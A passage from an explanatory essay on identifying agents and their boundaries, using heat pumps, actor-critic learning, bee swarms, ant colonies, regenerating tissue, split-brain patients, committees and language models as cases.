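Even this evidence doesn't prove there are two controllers. A single thermostat, set to 22, could send its usual signal to both pumps, plus a fixed 20 degrees of extra cooling to the east pump and 20 degrees of extra heating to the west one. The outputs would again be −14.3 and +25.7, and switching off either pump would have the same effect as with two controllers.

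The observer has to disturb the sensors separately to tell these arrangements apart. If each pump has its own thermostat, a lamp that warms the east sensor by one degree makes the east pump cool harder, by 19.5 degrees instead of 14.3. The room cools slightly, so the west pump heats harder, by 30.5 degrees instead of 25.7. If both pumps use the electrician's single sensor, warming it by one degree shifts both pumps about half a degree toward cooling.

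Powers's step of blocking the sensors one at a time also needs care here. If the observer blocks the east sensor, the east pump stays at its last output, and a 10-degree fall outdoors cools the room by 0.91 degrees instead of 0.48. Control is weaker but has not ended, so an observer looking for a single sensor whose loss ends control would not find one.

### Collective control

The same algebra works for any number of controllers of this type that act on one variable. Their apparent gain G is the sum of their gains, and their apparent reference value R is an average that gives more weight to the stronger controllers:

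G = g₁ + g₂ + …

R = (g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + …)/G

If the east pump had a gain of 15 and the west pump a gain of 5, the room would behave as though a single controller were set to 21.

According to Taylor (2023) in *Powers of Perceptual Control*, the sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated the case of two controllers at a 1993 meeting of the Control Systems Group. Taylor calls the single controller that the two appear to be a "giant virtual controller", and notes that an observer who can only apply disturbances gets exactly the results that a real controller would give. McClelland wanted to explain social life this way. In *Understanding Collective Control Processes*, McClelland (2006) argues that sociologists often describe people as having control over resources or one another, but have rarely asked how control works.

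Taylor reserves the term "collective control" for controllers that act on a common variable each is trying to control, or on something closely related to it. Climate change doesn't qualify, because the warming is a side effect of the energy people use to control other things. Disturbing the variable can help to distinguish the two cases, since controllers that are holding it steady will oppose the disturbance, while a disturbance to a side effect need not meet any opposition.

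Collective control doesn't require conflict either. Taylor imagines players around a slippery table who slide pebbles at a puck to move it onto a target. Each player can only knock the puck away from themselves, so players wait when their shot would push it further from the target. Together, they can move it in any direction. The team controls the puck's position better than any one player could, whereas the two heat pumps waste most of their output counteracting each other.

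The apparent controller may seem to control something that nobody senses. In Taylor's example, one person controls x + y and another, looking from a slightly different angle, controls 1.2x + 0.8y. An observer who disturbed the object in different directions might well conclude that somebody was controlling 1.1x + 0.9y.

An observer can also get the number of controllers right but draw the boundaries between them in the wrong places. Suppose two devices control the temperatures of a kitchen and a bedroom. One senses the sum of the two temperatures and keeps it at 40 degrees by warming or cooling both rooms equally. The other senses the difference and keeps the kitchen 4 degrees warmer than the bedroom by heating one room while cooling the other. If both remove their errors completely, the kitchen stays at 22 degrees and the bedroom at 18, and an observer would naturally infer a thermostat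 in each room. But if someone switches off the device that controls the sum when it is 10 degrees outside, the kitchen falls to 12 degrees and the bedroom to 8, still 4 degrees apart. In *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, Powers (2003) described a larger system in which each controller senses its own randomly weighted sum of all the variables. He concluded that an observer who saw only those variables could not tell what any of the controllers was controlling.

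### When the conflict escalates

The two heat pumps reach a standoff because each one's output is proportional to its error. A higher gain makes the conflict worse. With gains of 100, the room settles at 21.94 degrees while the east pump cools it by 194 degrees and the west pump heats it by 206. (Real pumps would reach their limits long before this.) Powers made the same point about people in 1973, writing that the better the control systems are, the more violent and disabling their conflict is (quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems*, 2013). His example was two people who arrive at opposite sides of a swinging door. Each pushes harder when the door moves the wrong way, so they don't just stop as two colliding rocks would.

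The standoff disappears if the pumps store a value and adjust it until the error is gone, like the controller that stored how much heat to supply. Suppose each pump starts at 6 degrees of warming, which holds the room at 22, and then changes its output by a quarter of its error at each step. The room is 2 degrees too warm for the east pump, which cuts its output by half a degree, and 2 degrees too cold for the west pump, which adds half a degree. The room stays at 22 while the outputs move steadily apart.

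If neither pump can heat or cool by more than 30 degrees, the west pump reaches its limit after 48 steps. The east pump then brings the room down to 20, and an observer who arrives later will see what looks like one controller set to 20. When it is 34 degrees outside, the east pump reaches its limit first, and the room ends up at 24. Taylor reports the same pattern in McClelland's demonstration. The virtual controller appeared only while the conflict was escalating. Once one side reached its maximum, the other controlled the variable as if it were the only controller.

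The outputs escalate even though each pump only corrects its own error. McClelland later modelled escalation in social conflicts on a computer. *Cycles of Conflict* (McClelland, 2014) presents the model as an alternative to a theory by the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained escalation by positive feedback but did not specify the dynamics mathematically.

### An actor and a critic

An observer would count the pumps as one controller or two depending on whether they looked at the temperature or at the pumps' outputs. Kenton and colleagues found a similar case with their causal test, which identifies systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. The case is a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose an action.

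Suppose the left lever on a machine pays 3 and the right lever pays 5. After some experience, the critic's estimates are also 3 and 5, and the actor pulls the lever on the right. Kenton and colleagues give the two components different utilities:

actor's utility = the critic's estimate for the chosen action

critic's utility = −(reward − that estimate)²

If the experimenter swaps the payments, the critic's estimates change to 5 and 3, and the actor starts pulling the left lever. But if the experimenter holds the estimates at 3 and 5 while swapping the payments, the actor keeps pulling the right lever. The payments therefore affect the actor only through the critic. The causal procedure identifies two decisions with separate goals, and so two agents.

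An observer who didn't know about the critic could record only the choice of lever, what the machine then does, and the reward. After each swap, the choice changes to the lever that now gives more reward, so the procedure identifies one agent, whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, one more detailed than the other.

Neither agent in the detailed description is trying to get reward. The actor's utility depends on the estimate, and the critic meets its objective if it predicts a reward of 3 and gets 3. Only the combination seeks reward, much as only the combination of pumps has a reference value of 22. Someone who examines the parts separately could therefore miss what the whole is trying to do. Kenton and colleagues describe a diagram that seems reasonable, in which the critic is the only agent. By a standard method of analysis, this diagram implies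 that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, which they consider wrong. They think the right diagram, with two agents, would need a new concept to express what the actor and critic influence jointly.

The simpler description works as long as nobody interferes with what it leaves out. If somebody raised the critic's estimate for the poorer lever to 9 and held it there, the actor would pull that lever and keep pulling it. An observer who knew only about an agent that wants reward could not explain this, but one who knew about the critic would expect it. An observer who treats the heat pumps as a single controller can predict the temperature in any weather, but not what happens when somebody switches one off.

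### A person and a robot with the same goal

The procedure groups decisions by goal, assigning two decisions to one agent if they adapt for the sake of the same goal. This is sensible when one person makes both decisions toward a single goal, but when different agents share a goal, the procedure wrongly treats them as one.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which a person and a robot take turns making four decisions. The person knows what they want, and the robot has to learn it by watching them. Both have the same utility. The procedure assigns all four decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as an error. They exclude such cases from their proof of correctness by assuming that separate agents have separate goals.

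One suggested remedy is to ask whether the decision rules depend on one another in a circle. Suppose a person who wants either tea or coffee presses a red or blue button, and a robot then brings a drink. The best button for tea depends on how the robot interprets the buttons, and the best interpretation depends on which button the person usually presses for tea. There is no such circle when the person fetches their own drink and remembers what they wanted, because they can choose the right drink without knowing which button they would have pressed.

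This would separate the person from the robot, but it might also count a forgetful person as two agents. Someone who leaves themselves a coloured note in the morning and has forgotten by evening what they wanted faces the same circle. The best colour depends on how they will read the note, and the best reading depends on which colour they would have used. An observer could say that the morning writer and the evening reader are different agents, although few people would. Kenton and colleagues only suggest this remedy and leave its development to future work.

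The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a regular customer tips a waiter after each meal. The tip adds to the waiter's income but can't improve the meal the customer has just eaten. But the waiter learns how the customer tips and gives better service, so the customer's tipping rule improves later meals. In a case like this, the procedure identifies the waiter as an agent but treats the customer's tip as a chance event, because it follows the effects of each decision and not the effects of the rule behind it.

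### Moving the boundary

Moving the boundary can change an agent's properties without changing anything in the room. Suppose the east thermostat sends its pump 1 volt for each degree of shortfall, and the pump delivers 10 degrees of warming per volt. The thermostat alone responds to each degree of shortfall with 1 volt, while a system that includes the pump responds with 10 degrees of warming. The loop gain is −10 either way, because it covers the whole circuit from the air through the devices and back to the air, so an observer can compare the loop gains of two systems without first deciding where each one ends.

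If we draw the boundary around the east pump and its thermostat, the west pump is part of the environment. The west pump adds 25.7 degrees to the 10 outside, so the east pump does exactly what it would do if it were alone in the room on a day of 35.7 degrees. Likewise, the west pump does what it would do alone on a day of −4.3 degrees, because neither device can distinguish the other's effect from the weather.

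How well an agent performs can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a robot looks for a prize under one of two cups, one red and one green, and the prize is always under the red cup. The robot's camera records only shades of grey, in which the cups look identical, so the robot finds the prize half the time. If the camera is part of the environment, the robot receives only grey images and no policy could do better, so it is performing perfectly. If the camera is part of the robot, its input is the coloured scene, and the best policy for that input would always find the prize, so the robot is only half as successful as it could be.

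Nan Jiang (2019) discussed this problem for reinforcement learning in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. An engineer can treat a processing step, such as converting images to grey, as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the highest reward an agent can expect in a given situation depends on that choice. Jiang therefore analysed one standard learning method in a way that gives the same guarantees wherever the boundary lies.

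Changing which variables the observer includes can also change which one is identified as the decision. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermometer, its blueprint, and whether its readings are correct. If the observer includes all three, the procedure identifies the blueprint as a decision made for the sake of correct readings. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the procedure identifies the thermometer itself as the decision, because its makers would have built a different one if people measured temperature on another scale, even though the finished thermometer, like the thermostat, doesn't adapt.

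### What makes a unit

If the boundary affects the answer so much, an observer needs a reason to choose one boundary over another. Observers can use several criteria, and the two heat pumps show how much these criteria differ.

A shared goal is the criterion that led Kenton and colleagues' procedure to merge the person and the robot. With the dials at 20 and 24, it gives two controllers. If somebody turns both dials to 22, it gives one, although nobody has touched the wiring. (Neither pump alone would count as an agent under their full procedure, any more than the thermostat did.)

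Counting agents by whether they share information gives a different result. The pumps sense the same air, but neither receives the other's readings or settings, so they count as two agents even when their dials match. A cable that let each pump use the other's readings would be a reason to count them as one. The person and the robot also count as two, because only the person knows at the start which drink they want.

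An observer can check this without opening the boxes by disturbing each part separately. When both dials are set to 22 degrees and it is 10 degrees outside, each pump supplies 5.7 degrees of warming. If a lamp warms the east sensor by one degree, the east pump's output falls to 0.5 degrees and the west pump's rises to 10.5. The west pump is counteracting the east pump's error, whereas two pumps on one sensor would both have made the same error. Separate disturbances are therefore more useful than a shared goal for predicting what will happen when one part fails, but the observer has to be able to reach each part.

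Other proposals define units without mentioning goals. In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. An observer can test a candidate by checking how well its current state predicts its next one, and can apply a stricter test by checking how much of that prediction remains after accounting for the environment. The proportional heat pumps do badly on the stricter test. A pump's current output may be a good guide to its output a minute later, but only because the room temperature has hardly changed. An observer who already knows the room temperature learns nothing more from the pump's previous output. A pump that stores a value does much better, since two such pumps in the same room could be at 5 and 30 degrees of warming, and each would stay near its own level for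 the next few steps. By this criterion, the escalating pumps are two units, while the proportional ones hardly count as units.

The pumps can count as one entity if the criterion is correlation between parts. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. He considers every way of dividing the pattern and scores it by the division whose parts raise each other's probability least. Suppose the outdoor temperature is equally likely to be 10 or 0 degrees. The east pump's output is then −14.3 or −9.5, and the west pump's is 25.7 or 30.5. An observer initially gives a west output of 25.7 a probability of one half, but can be certain of it after seeing an east output of −14.3. The two outputs therefore belong to one entity by this criterion, although the pumps are working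 against each other. The outputs and the reading of an ordinary thermometer on the wall would also form an entity together. One pump's outputs over successive minutes could form another if the weather changes slowly, so the criterion allows several overlapping entities.

Biehl takes an agent to be an entity that also acts, perceives and pursues goals. Soap bubbles meet his criterion for an entity, but that isn't enough to make them agents. His thesis defines action and perception but not the pursuit of goals, so an observer can't use it to decide whether a reference value of 22 belongs to anything. It does address the problem of identifying the same object over time when objects move and collide, which doesn't arise with the heat pumps because they are fixed to walls. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, small patterns called gliders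 travel across the grid and sometimes collide. An observer who picks out objects separately at each moment may not be able to tell whether a glider that emerges from a collision is one of those that went in. Biehl therefore looks for patterns that already extend over time.

He finds the same difficulty in the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of living things, which relies on Markov blankets. A set of variables forms a Markov blanket around a system if, once an observer knows their values, the system's interior and its surroundings carry no further information about each other. For a heat pump, the sensor reading and the output could form a blanket, because the room and the circuits affect each other only through them. Each pump then has its own blanket and counts as one unit, but the two sensors and two outputs together also form a blanket around the pair, so the pair counts as one unit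 too. A sealed clock also has a blanket.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating such a blanket as the real boundary of an organism. They point out that Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying calculations in statistical models, and argue that inferring a boundary in the world from one in the model requires further philosophical assumptions. The heat pumps support this objection. If an observer models only the weather and the room temperature, the model has no variable for either pump, so no blanket in it could separate them. Once the observer adds the sensors and outputs, they can draw a blanket around each pump.

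## Colonies, organisations and divided brains

An observer who is unsure whether two heat pumps act as one controller or two can warm each sensor separately and see which pump responds. Researchers have run similar tests on bees, flatworms and people with surgically divided brains. These cases are harder than the heat pumps because the parts also exchange signals.

### A swarm chooses a home

In spring, several thousand honeybees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days. Several hundred of the oldest bees act as scouts and look for a cavity to live in. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance to tell other scouts where it is, dancing more intensely for a better site. Most of the swarm never visits a site and most scouts visit only one, yet according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study*, swarms consistently agree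 on the best site. The same end state recurs, with thousands of bees occupying one good cavity, though nothing in the process stays near a set value as the temperature of a heated room does.

In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) studied how scouts for different nest sites affect one another. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and offered each swarm two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other, then recorded which bees interrupted which dances. A bee interrupts a dance with a stop signal, a brief vibration that she usually delivers by butting the dancer with her head. A dancer seldom reacts to one signal, but several make her more likely to stop.

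While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. When one site had attracted enough scouts, some bees began piping, a sound that prepares the swarm for flight. From then on, dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. So the scouts behaved like two opposed groups until the decision and like one group afterwards. In two other swarms with only one box to consider, 26 percent of dancers received stop signals before the decision, compared with 66 percent in the swarms with two boxes.

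A model in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* helps to explain what the headbutts do. Let x and y be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and u the share committed to neither. Scouts discover each site at rate γ, abandon it at rate α, recruit others at rate ρ and stop scouts for the other site at rate σ:

dx/dt = γu − αx + ρxu − σxy

dy/dt = γu − αy + ρyu − σxy

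Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in one site's lead over the other:

d(x − y)/dt = (ρu − α)(x − y)

A lead grows if ρu is greater than α, which requires enough uncommitted scouts to recruit. Suppose γ is 0.1, α is 0.25 and ρ is 1 per hour. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 40 percent of scouts at each site and 20 percent uncommitted. Since 0.2 is less than 0.25, any small lead dies away and the swarm never decides. With σ at 1.8, an even split leaves half the scouts uncommitted, so a lead of a few bees grows until about 73 percent of scouts favour one site and 2 percent the other. If scouts stop every dancer they meet, including those for their own site, the lead dies away again. Seeley and colleagues' model gave the same pattern. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that the simulated colony deadlocked both without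 headbutts and with indiscriminate ones.

Seeley and colleagues compare the swarm to models of decisions in the primate brain, where groups of neurons gather evidence for different options and inhibit one another. If a monkey makes a single choice despite this inhibition, headbutting among the bees is no reason to deny that the swarm does too. But the comparison doesn't establish that the swarm is an agent, because similar equations could describe two rival political campaigns, which don't form a single agent.

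### One ant or a whole colony

Biologists can give the same choice to an ant colony and to one of its members. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) did this with a species that nests in crevices, in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*. They destroyed the ants' old home and offered a good site with a small entrance, a poor one with a large entrance, or both. They then timed how long a lone ant or a whole colony took to move the brood.

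| Two sites on offer, compared with one | Lone ants | Colonies |
|---|---|---|
| All choices | Slower | Faster |
| When they chose the poor site | No clear difference | Faster |
| When they chose the good site | Slower | No clear difference |

Lone ants seem to compare the sites, which takes time. A colony's choice is more like a race, in which separate groups of ants assess the sites and the first group to gather enough support wins. Suppose a colony with only one site available would take one, two or three hours to choose it, with equal probability. The average is two hours, but the earlier of two such times averages 1.56 hours. When there is an alternative, a colony usually chooses a poor site only if support for it builds unusually fast, which explains why colonies that chose the poor site did so sooner when they had an alternative.

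According to *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, an ant in this genus that has found a site leads others there one at a time, and pauses longer before doing so if the site is poor. When enough scouts are leading others to a site, they switch to carrying their nestmates, which is quicker. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) modelled a related species with an even simpler rule, in which an ant recruits for a site if its quality exceeds her threshold and otherwise keeps searching. The colony can therefore pick the better of two sites without any ant having compared them.

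This doesn't make the colony's choice a mere copy of its members' choices. When Sasaki and colleagues' species faces four good and four poor sites instead of one of each, lone ants choose almost at random, while colonies do as well as before. Lone ants are also more easily swayed by decoys, options that nobody should choose but that change how attractive the others look. Colonies aren't always better, though. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (2026) cites an experiment in which colonies beat individuals at a difficult perceptual task but did worse at an easy one. Someone who knew only how a single ant chooses would predict the colony badly, so it is useful to describe the colony as a chooser in its own right. The simple rule is still a good explanation of how it chooses. (A lone ant is also an odd standard of comparison, since workers rarely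 have to choose a home by themselves.)

### Foraging in the desert

Red harvester ants gather seeds in the deserts of the American Southwest. *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions* explains how a colony matches its foraging to the food supply even though no ant assesses that supply. A forager searches until she finds a seed and then goes straight home, so foragers return faster when seeds are plentiful. Ants inside the nest touch the returning foragers with their antennae, and more frequent contacts make the ants inside more likely to go out. In *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants*, Pless, Queirolo and colleagues (2015) found that ants that left the nest to forage had experienced more contacts than those that stayed.

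When food becomes scarce, this mechanism sends out fewer ants, whereas a controller of food intake would send out more. An observer might guess that the colony keeps its food intake steady, as a thermostat keeps a room warm, but that guess fails Powers's test because the response adds to the disturbance instead of opposing it. The response makes more sense given that ants lose water in dry air, so a colony may do better to forage mainly when each trip is short. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* (Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman, 2013) describes 94 trials, with 17 colonies over three years, that changed the rate at which foragers returned. Returning foragers had a stronger effect on departures when the air was more humid. The colony's balance of food and water may be what matters, but the link between returns and departures doesn't show that the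 colony holds this balance near a set value.

Gordon and colleagues also found that some colonies foraged more than others year after year. Harvester ant workers live for only about a year, so the difference comes from something that outlasts them. This is a reason to treat the colony as a unit, similar to the criterion that a unit carries information from past to future. But the same queen may simply keep producing similar daughters, in which case the colony persists as a family does and need not control anything.

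### Cells that restore a face

A tadpole is also a large group of cells, and the biologist Michael Levin has argued that groups of cells pursue goals of their own. In 2012, he and two colleagues disturbed the development of frog embryos so that jaws and other parts of the face formed in the wrong places. Many of the faces became largely normal as the tadpoles grew, with some parts moving in ways they don't in ordinary development. The arrangement of the face is therefore a candidate for what the cells control. They approach it from abnormal starting points, which is the plasticity that McShea looks for in goal-directed behaviour.

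An experiment on planarian flatworms is more like turning a thermostat's dial. A piece cut from the middle of a flatworm normally grows a head at one end and a tail at the other. In 2017, Levin's laboratory briefly blocked the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange electrical signals, and about a quarter of the pieces grew two heads. The rest looked normal, but when the researchers cut them again in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces also grew two heads. The treatment had lastingly changed the form that the tissue would restore, without changing its genes.

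Levin set out his wider argument in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The extent of an agent depends on the size of the goals it can pursue, in space and time.
2. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits.
3. When cells are joined by channels, each responds to the state of its neighbours as well as its own, so together they can correct errors in something much larger, such as a limb.
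4. The group is then an agent with a larger goal, and its cells remain agents with smaller ones.

He describes cancer as a reversal of step 3, in which cells lose contact with the group and go back to looking after themselves. In a 2022 paper, he added that how much agency to attribute is a practical question. If an engineer can change an animal's form more easily by resetting a target than by directing each cell, that is a reason to describe the tissue in terms of its target.

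The philosopher Fred Adams objected in *Cognition wars* (2018) to similar claims about bacteria and plants, arguing that cognition requires states with genuine content, not just information processing. A more specific difficulty for Levin's argument is that a simple mechanism can restore a form without any part of the mechanism representing the finished form. The biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed such a mechanism in the 1960s. In his example, the level of a chemical falls evenly from 1 at one end of a strip of cells to 0 at the other. Cells turn blue where the level is above 2/3, white between 2/3 and 1/3, and red below 1/3, which produces a French flag. If someone cuts the strip in half and the new ends return to levels 1 and 0, each half becomes a smaller but complete flag.

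Wolpert's flag model undermines the claim that restoring a form takes a richer agent. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that tissue is a controller, because the ends of the strip still have to detect the cut and reset their levels. The flatworm result supports the controller claim well, since a brief change had a lasting effect, as a new reference value would. None of these experiments shows that the tissue learns from the consequences of its actions.

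### Two hemispheres in one body

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and has finer control of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. After the operation, the patient's body still behaves in a coordinated way, but researchers disagree about whether one or two agents are coordinating it.

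*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on opposing sides, describes the classic evidence for two agents. When an object appears on the left, a patient may say they saw nothing, then pick out the correct object with their left hand. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but couldn't explain why. In another experiment, a digit flashed on the left, Joe guessed it aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he got it right. This looks like one agent helping another, though a single agent who knew the digit but struggled to say it might do the same.

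Split-brain patients can also do two things at once that other people can't. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites a search task that patients completed about twice as fast when the experimenters divided the display between the left and right visual fields. Dividing the display didn't help people with intact brains. But nobody counts a healthy brain as several agents, even though it runs many processes in parallel, so searching both sides at once doesn't necessarily mean that a patient is two agents.

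Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients seem ordinary and report feeling unchanged. Experiments in *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) also cast doubt on the classic description. Two patients could report the location and identity of objects anywhere in view at well above chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech. Yet they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent.

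Volz and colleagues thought that two agents could also produce these results. Either hemisphere may be able to point with either hand, and some information may pass through connections deeper in the brain. The hemispheres may also have learned to cue each other through tiny movements. One patient could name digits from 2 to 9 shown on the left, but took longer for the larger ones. He explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out".

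Drawings can mislead an observer in a similar way. One patient who saw the words "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides drew both with his left hand, as though he had combined them. When the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire with a dog on top. Both hemispheres had evidently influenced the same hand, but neither had combined the words to mean a hot dog.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three people whose corpus callosum had been surgically cut all the way through with one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched one of a blindfolded patient's fingers, and the patient showed the same place on that hand or on the other. A patient who guessed would be right 20 to 25 percent of the time.

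| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

TJ said she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand, though that hand could locate touches on itself perfectly. BT passed every test as if his corpus callosum were intact. Bekir and colleagues had expected his remaining fibres to carry only visual information. They suggest that his brain reorganised in the six years since the operation. All four patients still had their deeper connections, so those connections were not enough to unite the hemispheres in the other three.

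Bekir and colleagues see no evidence in their results for the single control that Pinto's team reported. This is convincing for TJ, but three or eight trials are too few to show that another patient transferred nothing. NR correctly named three of five objects in his left hand, which Bekir and colleagues counted as no better than chance because the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients may also really differ, since they have had different operations and years to adapt. Giving one count for split brains in general is therefore risky.

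### What would count as a second agent

In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter holds that a split-brain patient has two minds and contains two agents, but is still one person. Her argument begins with the way mental states normally affect one another directly, as when seeing a key produces the belief that there is a key. After the operation, this still happens within each hemisphere, but the two hemispheres mostly affect each other through actions and their visible results. For instance, the speaking hemisphere may find out that there was a picture of a key only by watching the left hand point to it. Schechter concludes that thinking takes place within each hemisphere more than across the two together.

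Two thinkers can be directly connected and still be two. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains are joined, but nobody takes them for one person. There is some evidence that Krista can see what Tatiana is looking at while her own eyes are closed. Their parents reportedly learned that Tatiana disliked ketchup when only Krista was eating it and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue. Schechter suggests counting agents by whether each side can make decisions independently. This is hard to see when they share a body, because even two agents with different intentions would have to go to the same places.

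De Haan and colleagues propose a test that avoids this problem. A patient would choose one of four options by imagining something associated with it, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and picked each option equally often, they should agree on about five trials in 20. If they agreed on all 20, a single decision on each trial would be the more natural explanation, although both hemispheres might have the same preferences or exchange signals that the scanner misses. Independent choices would be harder to reconcile with a single agent.

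De Haan and colleagues mention proposals that a split-brain patient has one and a half points of view, or two that share some experiences. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) measures consciousness by how much a system integrates information. Cutting the connections in its simplified model left two highly integrated systems and a much less integrated one that included both. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) argues for one conscious mind, because a patient who no longer combined visual information automatically could still do so deliberately. De Haan and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient in 2020, and results from the new patients have not resolved the disagreement about what a second agent would have to do.

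### A committee that disagrees with its members

Members of an organisation are clearly agents, so the dispute is about whether the organisation is one too. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara run a housing association. They agree that they should replace the boiler if and only if it is unsafe and they can afford a new one.

| | Is it unsafe? | Can we afford a new one? | Should we replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
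| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent, a problem called the discursive dilemma. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that another way of counting votes on each question separately can't solve it. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group views while also accepting every combination of consistent opinions, treating members alike, and settling each question by the same rule from the answers to that question alone.

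List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an association that wants to act on consistent reasons must be willing to hold some views that most of its members don't share. It could vote only on the first two questions and derive the third, in which case it would replace the boiler even though two of its three members oppose this. Its voting procedure is the mechanism that keeps its views consistent. List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the way the members are organised fix the group's attitudes, but they argue that the group is an agent in its own right because its view on a question can't be inferred from its members' views on that question.

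One reply is that an observer who knows all the members' answers and the procedure can work out the result without mentioning a group agent. Lars Moen adds in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023) that members vote strategically. Ben doesn't want a new boiler, so he could say that the old one is safe. The members would then vote two to one that it is safe, and the association would keep it. An observer who treated the association as an agent would say that it now believed the boiler to be safe, even though two of the three members would still think it dangerous. To predict Ben's vote, the observer has to know what Ben wants.

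This is a good reason to look beyond the group to its members, but the group's views can still help predict what it will do. A tenant who knows only that the association has officially declared the boiler safe can expect the association to refuse to pay for repairs, however its members voted. The tenant can treat the association as an agent when making this prediction and still accept that its members' attitudes explain everything it does.

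### How people count groups

People can see a group as an agent without an argument like List and Pettit's. In 1999, Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres adapted Heider and Simmel's film by replacing each shape with a group of small shapes that moved together. In the conditions that most encouraged people to see a group as an agent, they described the groups as purposeful to the same extent as single shapes. Groups without structured movement gave a weaker impression. Viewers could therefore treat several separate objects as one agent.

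The more mind people attribute to a group, the less they seem to attribute to its members. Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported this trade-off in 2012, after asking people to rate groups, such as companies, and the members of those groups. Groups that seemed to have more of a mind also seemed more cohesive and more responsible for their actions. The bees and ants give no reason to think this trade-off is necessary. An observer can describe both the colony and the ant as choosing, because the two descriptions predict different things.

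People also ascribe some mental states to companies more readily than others. *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, by Theriault and Young, describes a 2008 study in which Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that it sounds natural to say that a corporation believes new stores will increase its revenue, but odd to say that it feels depressed when they don't. This contrast is close to the distinction psychologists draw between agency and experience. Later work suggested that people mean it literally when they say a corporation believes something.

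It is less clear whether people everywhere refuse to ascribe feelings to groups. Bryce Huebner and colleagues found in 2010 that students in Hong Kong were more willing than American students to ascribe them. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery objected that Knobe and Prinz had compared groups with individuals too directly, since a corporation can't cry or lie awake at night. People may find it odd to call a corporation depressed because it can't do what depressed people do, rather than because they think groups can't feel.

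### Language models

With language models, researchers disagree even about what to count. One network can serve many thousands of conversations at once, and a single conversation may include several characters. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that a chatbot gives a false impression of one lasting partner, when different machines may produce successive parts of the same conversation. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), suggests that the user's partner is something closer to the conversation, a running instance of the model that continues through one thread. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, puts more weight on the character. It proposes that training selects an assistant from the many characters a network can simulate, and leaves open whether the network has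 goals beyond the assistant's. Disturbing the candidates separately doesn't settle which one to count, because each disturbance works at a different level. Changing the text of one conversation affects only that conversation, changing the network's weights can affect all of them, and an instruction to play someone else changes the character while the network and the conversation continue.

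## Whether an attribution of agency can be correct

An observer can treat a language model's network, one of its conversations or the character it plays as the agent, and nobody has a test that shows which is correct. Attributions of agency may therefore be convenient without ever being correct. Dennett rejected that conclusion, but he also rejected the view that beliefs are things in the head that a scientist could find, like cells or blood vessels.

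### The Martian physicists

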